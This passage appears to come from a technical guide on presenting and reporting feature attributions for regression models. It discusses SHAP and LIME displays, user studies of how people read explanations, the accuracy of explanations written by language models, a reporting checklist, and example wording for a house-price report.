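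Higgs and colleagues measured the ratio of the strongest to the weakest growth at each point. As this ratio rose, the attribution error, measured against the matching explanation, fell for six of the seven methods, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80, but the forecast error rose, with a correlation of 0.23.

Suppose every house in a town has an area between 99 and 101 m², and each square metre adds 2,000 to the price. Ignoring area would add at most 2,000 to a model's error on prices of around 380,000, so testing the model on held-out houses from the same town would not reveal the mistake. If the model then predicted the price of a 120 m² house, the explanation of that prediction would give area a contribution of zero instead of +40,000.

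## Reporting an attribution so that others read it correctly

An attribution that passes these checks can still mislead people if the chart or text leaves out the reference, the unit or the model's error.

### Reading the usual displays

A *waterfall plot* starts at the base value and adds one bar per feature. Each bar begins where the previous one ended, so the last bar ends at the prediction. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes the bars as ordered by magnitude, and the SHAP package puts the smallest at the bottom. For the example house, the plot goes from 380,000 down to 370,000 for age, then up to 410,000 for area. Intermediate totals may not match the model's prediction for any real case. For the obese smoker compared with a healthy person, the plot rises from 3,000 to 10,500 for obesity and then to 26,000 for smoking, but the insurance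 model never predicts 10,500 for anyone.

A *force plot* shows the same contributions in one horizontal bar, with the positive ones on the left and the negative ones on the right, meeting at the prediction. Area's section runs from 370,000 to 410,000 and age's from 410,000 to 420,000. The base value is marked separately at 380,000 and is not at either end of the bar.

LIME plots each coefficient as a bar starting at zero and labels it with a bin, such as "100 < area ≤ 125". The chart doesn't show the bars adding up to the prediction, so the report should print the surrogate's prediction for the house, 402,000, next to the model's, 410,000.

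A table gives exact amounts but makes it harder to compare sizes at a glance. The ELI5 package colours positive contributions green and negative ones red, while SHAP's charts use red for positive. Readers who know only one convention could misread every sign in output that uses the other, so it helps to print plus and minus signs.

### Axis range, order and grouped features

If each chart's axis fits its own bars, the bar for a contribution of 5,000 in one house's chart can look as long as the bar for 50,000 in another's. Charts that readers will compare need the same axis range and the same order of features. Sorting features by absolute contribution works well for a single house, but the order changes from house to house. Sorting also makes nearly equal contributions look clearly ranked. If two features contribute +10,400 and −10,000, each with a standard error of 750, another run could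 easily reverse their order.

Charts of models with many features often combine the smallest contributions into one bar for "all other features". If 30 such features contribute +1,000 each, that bar is +30,000 and may be the longest in the chart, although none of the features matters much alone. If 15 contribute +3,000 and 15 contribute −3,000, they cancel and the bar has zero length. Printing the number of features in the bar, with separate positive and negative totals, avoids both misunderstandings.

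### How people read and use attributions

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a census table with planted faults and a model that predicted whether people had high incomes. The researchers had, for example, changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38. The participants used either SHAP charts or the charts of an additive model. They noticed 2.5 of six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the peak at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another asked whether reading sizes off a force plot required calipers. Many overlooked differences in axis range and so misjudged the contributions.

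In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared at the top. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others but were no more likely to voice suspicions about it. Users of the additive model's charts read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did, but the two groups were also looking at different models.

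In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Within each experiment, all participants saw the same regression predictions of New York apartment prices, but the model used either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely when it was right. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct these errors. In a later experiment, this difference almost disappeared when participants saw a note saying that the apartments were unusual, which suggests that the coefficients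 had distracted people. A chart with many contributions might also distract its readers from unusual inputs.

Recent experiments on house prices have also found little benefit from showing contributions. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's predictions. With one of the two models tested, the prediction alone reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding a table of SHAP values in dollars gave nearly the same reduction, 5.88 points. Highlighting the features that gave the model information missing from people's own guesses increased the reduction to 6.94 points. The example screen lists contributions such as −13,300 dollars for having no fireplace, but no base value, so readers can't tell what the contributions are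 measured against.

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared feature importance scores with counterfactuals, which describe changes to a house that would move its predicted price past a chosen threshold. Among 236 participants, only those who saw counterfactuals with ranges of feature values estimated prices significantly better than people with no explanation. This format did not differ significantly from the importance scores, although the researchers call it superior. No explanation helped people predict the model's output for new houses.

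Whether a display states the contributions directly matters more than which display is chosen. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), 438 people, mostly non-experts, each used one of six displays to answer questions about a loan classifier. Average comprehension scores were 41.2 for LIME's display, 39.7 for waterfall plots, 38.7 for force plots and 36.3 for ELI5 tables. These four used the same contribution values, so the scores compare designs rather than attribution methods. Individual curves scored 23.9, but the questions were about which features pushed the decision and how strongly, which readers have to infer from a curve. None of the questions covered the meaning of the base value.

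### Explanations written by language models

Some readers prefer text to charts. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert focus study on explanations under European data protection law, participants found SHAP plots confusing, and one asked for more written detail. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that people answered more questions about credit decisions correctly when they read a story based on SHAP values than when they saw only the values.

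A written account of an attribution is useful only if it matches the attribution. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) measure this by having a language model extract each feature's rank, sign and value (the feature's own value, such as 120 m², not its contribution) from the text. A program then calculates the share of each that is correct. Texts written by four language models had about 96% to nearly 100% of the signs and 82% to 91% of the ranks right, compared with about 97% of the signs and 94% to 97% of the ranks in texts written by people.

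The researchers then reversed the signs and the order of importance in the input tables. Depending on the language model, 15% to 31% of the signs in the texts matched the original table instead of the reversed one. The language models seem to have replaced implausible signs with plausible ones. A language model could do the same with a correct but surprising contribution. For example, the 120 m² house gets −60,000 for area when compared with the large houses in town, but a language model might still write that its generous size raises the price.

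*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models on 400 unfavourable decisions in credit, employment and education. Each text the models wrote had to explain the three largest SHAP values.

| Language model | Correct signs | Correct ranks | Correct feature values |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| gpt-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
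| mistral-large-2512 | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| ministral-14b | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

If sign errors were independent, about one text in 25 from the best model would contain a wrong sign, as would almost two in three from gpt-4o-mini. In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases.

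*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to write the explanation and another to grade its accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a fixed rule to compare the ranks, signs and values extracted from the explanation with the SHAP table, and returns any errors for correction. A fixed rule is more dependable than a language model for this comparison, although a language model still has to extract the information correctly. For a regression, the check should also cover the amounts, units and reference. It is simpler to insert the numbers with a template and have the language model write only the surrounding text.

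That text needs checking too. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ask a language model to suggest why each feature had its effect. These suggestions come from the language model's general knowledge, not from the model being explained, so readers shouldn't take them as evidence about causes.

Even an accurate written explanation may not help people judge a prediction. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) explained a regression model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, used in place of human readers, judged how large each forecast's error was. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the correct one and 45.8% with one about another week, differences small enough to be due to chance. The correct explanation raised their confidence slightly, from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5.

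When the researchers replaced past consumption with values that didn't fit the season, the judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without a text, but only 15% with one. People may react differently, but it still makes sense to put a warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, as Lukassen and colleagues suggest, rather than rely on the text to include one.

### The reporting checklist

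Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. For a tabular regression, it comes down to the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Type of model, training data, the row explained, and whether the output is a price or its logarithm |
| 2. Features and display | Any columns that the analyst combined or left out, and any rounding |
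| 3. Reference | Which rows, how many, and how the analyst chose them |
| 4. Absent features | Interventional or conditional treatment, or how LIME draws its altered rows |
| 5. Path or sampling | The algorithm and its number of steps, orders or subsets |
| 6. Axioms | Above all, whether the method satisfies completeness |
| 7. Approximation | Random seeds and the standard error of each contribution |
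| 8. Sanity check | Whether the contributions change when the analyst retrains the model on shuffled outcomes |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Results of a deletion test and of repeated explanations |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Strongly correlated features, unrealistic rows, large interactions |

For exact Shapley values, items 5 and 7 take only a few words, and item 8 mostly tests the software. Sarpong and Commey state in their example TreeSHAP report that there is no sampling error, but this ignores any error from the choice of the 1,000 reference rows.

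None of the ten items covers the base value or the model's prediction error. A regression report needs both so that readers know what the contributions are measured from and how far the prediction may be from the real price.

### A model report

Suppose the analyst trained the house model on 1,000 sales, with prices in euros. The main text of a report could read:

> The model predicts a sale price of 410,000 euros for this house, which has 120 m² and is 30 years old. Its average prediction for the 1,000 houses in the training data, which average 100 m² and 20 years, is 380,000 euros. Compared with that average, this house's area raises the prediction by 40,000 euros and its age lowers it by 10,000 euros. The model is a linear regression on area and age. The contributions are exact interventional Shapley values for the price in euros, with all 1,000 houses as background data. When the method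 treats a feature as absent, it draws that feature's value from these houses regardless of the other feature. Area and age are unrelated in the training data, and this house's values are well within the range of both. On houses outside the training data, the model's root mean squared error is about 35,000 euros. The contributions explain the prediction but do not show how much an extension or a renovation would change the sale price.

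The results of the checks can go in an appendix. Wording matters in the main text because a small change can make a correct statement false or unsupported. The first three incorrect sentences below correspond to claims that Sarpong and Commey found in published papers.

| Incorrect | Correct |
|---|---|
| "The house's area caused its high price." | "The house's area raises the predicted price by 40,000 euros compared with the average prediction." |
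| "One more square metre would add 40,000 euros." | "One more square metre would raise the prediction by 2,000 euros." |
| "Area matters more than age in the housing market." | "Area moved this prediction further from the average than age did." |
| "Age has a negative effect of 10,000 euros on house prices." | "This house is older than average, which lowers its predicted price by 10,000 euros." |
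| "Area makes up 9.8% of the price." | "Area contributes +40,000 euros and age −10,000 euros to a difference of +30,000 euros from the average prediction." |
| "The contributions add up, so the price is right." | "The contributions add up to the prediction, but the model's typical error is about 35,000 euros." |
| "If the obese smoker did not smoke, the predicted cost would be 15,500 lower." | "If we change smoking to 'no', the predicted cost falls by 23,000, from 26,000 to 3,000." |
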